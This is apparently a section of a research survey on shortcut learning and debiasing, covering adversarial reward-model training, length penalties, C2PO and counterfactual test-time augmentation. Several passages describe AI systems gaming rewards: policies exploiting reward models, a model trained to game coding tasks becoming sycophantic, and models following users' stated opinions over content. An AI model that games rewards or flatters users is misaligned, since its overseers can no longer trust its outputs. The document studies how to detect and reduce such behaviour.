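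Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary ones. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark showed almost none of this benefit. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to each other, as with the fixed distractors in reading comprehension.

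The search looks for answers on which the two reward models disagree, so it can miss a shortcut that both share. Suppose the second model's score has ten times the weight of the target's, a value within the range Bukharin and colleagues tried. An answer that scores 2 with both gives the adversary a reward of $2-20=-18$, while one that scores 1 with the target and −1 with the second gives it $1+10=11$. If both models overrate length, the adversary is not rewarded for exploiting it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but report that their policies showed little unwanted growth in length in a synthetic experiment, even though the method used no information about length.

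Two studies extend the approach. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploitation from the reward model's internal vectors. They report that a detector trained in one domain helps suppress exploits in others. After training to game coding tasks, the exploiting model also became more sycophantic, although its training had not directly rewarded sycophancy. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies trained with adversarially trained reward models drifted less from the original model and did better with a language-model judge. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly improve preference scores over medium-strength training.

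### When a length penalty changes something else

Generative models can also replace one shortcut with another, as classifiers did in the experiments with planted cues. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a strong reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, but did not change on multiple-choice questions. In four runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

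Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. That fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models score hedged answers lower, but the length penalty may also have discouraged hedging directly. It subtracts 0.4 or 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, so dropping the hedge raises the total reward even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on confidence. Exempting hedges from the token count would help separate the two explanations.

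Either way, a test on a fixed set of answers could miss the problem, because the reward model may ignore length on those answers and behave differently on the ones that the policy learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. None of the 30 published works they examined on reducing such biases reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. Testing the trained policy's own answers for several biases at once can distinguish them.

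### Contrasting valid and biased reasoning

*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Each of its 15,388 training examples has a question and two chains of reasoning written by GPT-4o. One reaches the correct answer from the content, while the other reaches a wrong answer by explicitly using a named shortcut, such as word overlap or the assumption that doctors are male.

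The method scores each chain by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by 0.1, which prevents the longer chain from getting a lower score merely because it has more tokens. If $\Delta$ is the valid chain's score minus the biased one's, the loss is

$$-\lambda\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\lambda)\max(0,\delta-\Delta)^2$$

The first term resembles ordinary preference training and weakens as $\Delta$ grows. The second continues to increase $\Delta$ until it reaches $\delta$, which Feng and colleagues set to 1. The average log-probabilities then differ by 10, so a typical token in the valid chain is about 22,000 times as likely as one in the biased chain. Few pairs are likely to reach that gap, so the second term almost always stays active in practice.

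The prompt for C2PO's biased reasoning chain has to name a shortcut, although Feng and colleagues describe the method as discovering shortcuts. The method tests whether the model prefers that chain. Developers also need the correct answer and a plausible biased one. C2PO is therefore closer to training on adversarial examples than to gradient reversal. It penalises reasoning that states the cue, so a model could still follow the cue without stating it.

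A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with C2PO scored 99.6% on HANS. Some of its training examples came from HANS, though not the test items, so this result resembles BERT's perfect score after training on HANS-like pairs. Models trained with other preference methods scored up to 99.0%, and the comparison did not include a gradient-reversal adversary.

The results on ordinary inference are unclear. This model scores 98.1% on MultiNLI in one table and 65.9% in another, although its scores on the other five benchmarks the tables share are identical. If the lower figure is right, a model that is nearly perfect on HANS is worse than GPT-4 (80.1%) at the task HANS was designed to diagnose.

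C2PO's training did not include two tests of social bias, WinoBias and StereoSet. On WinoBias, which tests whether models link pronouns to stereotypical occupations, C2PO scored about 50% with both main models, no better than the other methods. On StereoSet, it beat the best alternative by 3.2 points with Llama 2 but only matched it with the DeepSeek model. These results are weak evidence that C2PO transfers to new biases.

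### Changing the prompt when the model is used

Developers can also change the model's input rather than the model itself. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) produce a version of the input for every value of the shortcut and average the model's predictions. In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a mathematical solution is correct, and the prompt ends with the user's opinion (correct, incorrect or unsure).

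They fine-tuned models on data in which the opinion "incorrect" accompanied 95% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones. The other two opinions split the rest equally. If opinion and content are independent given the label, the opinion "incorrect" lowers the log-odds that a solution is correct by a fixed 2.94, and either of the others raises them by the same amount.

Suppose the content alone gives a solution a 60% chance of being correct. The model then predicts 7% when the stated opinion is "incorrect" and 97% when it is "correct" or "unsure". Averaging the three predictions equally gives 67%, whichever opinion the user gave. This overstates the chance but still ranks solutions in the right order, because the same shifts apply to all of them. Weighting each prediction by how often its opinion appears with such content in training (41% for "incorrect" and 29.5% for each of the others)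 gives exactly 60%.

Calculating those weights normally requires the training data. Matton and colleagues instead estimate them from the probability the model assigns to each version of the text, and use equal weights if checks on unlabelled examples suggest the estimates are unreliable. They then reversed the link between shortcut and label in the test data. The second task was to distinguish attorneys from paralegals using their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The table shows AUC, where 0.5 is chance, averaged over six models with up to 12 billion parameters.

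| Task and training | Original input | Averaged | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading, trained on all tokens | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Grading, trained on the label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Grading, no fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, trained on all tokens | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, trained on the label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

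Averaging almost eliminates the damage on occupations. On grading, it takes the models from following the user to doing the task moderately well.

Matton and colleagues compare averaging with training on balanced data, but not with an adversary. In principle, averaging avoids the adversary's main problem, because the model's vectors can keep the opinion. The average includes every opinion, so the original one no longer affects the result. Developers must know the shortcut and all its values, and they need an editor that changes nothing else. The editor could miss an opinion that the user only implies. The method also needs one prediction per value and works on probabilities for a yes-or-no label, so free-form answers can't be averaged in the same way.

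### Stronger pretraining and the need for debiasing

Pretraining alone once seemed to rival debiasing. RoBERTa scored about 20 points higher than BERT on HANS, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained about 4 to 10 points by training BERT not to rely on word overlap, so an ordinary RoBERTa could beat a debiased BERT. If this trend had continued, newer models would hardly need debiasing.

Feng and colleagues' results do not show such a trend. Without further training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 57.1% on HANS and GPT-4 scored 65.1%, about the level of ordinary BERT. The comparison is rough, because these models answered from a prompt while BERT had been trained on MultiNLI. The prompt also offered three labels although HANS has two, and the scores are not split by label, so some errors may be unrelated to word overlap.

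The grading task is more direct evidence. The untuned models had an AUC of 0.113 on data where the user's opinion usually pointed to the wrong answer. Nobody had fine-tuned them on the planted correlation, so they already tended to follow the user's opinion. Size did not protect reward models either. Human judges found that most attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model succeeded. None of these systems is among the strongest of 2026, which may resist such cues better.

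Pretraining should also help with some shortcuts more than others. A model that represents sentence structure well can use it instead of word overlap. But if the preference data reward agreement or length, training won't steer a more capable policy away from them, and that policy may be better at producing them.

Debiasing against word overlap still greatly improved the 7-billion-parameter model. Its HANS score rose from 57.1% without further training to 81.6% with a preference method that penalises uneven rewards, and to 93.7% when Feng and colleagues added C2PO. The added training included examples built around the same shortcut, so the gain shows that targeted training still works on a newer model, but not that such training would protect the model from other cues.
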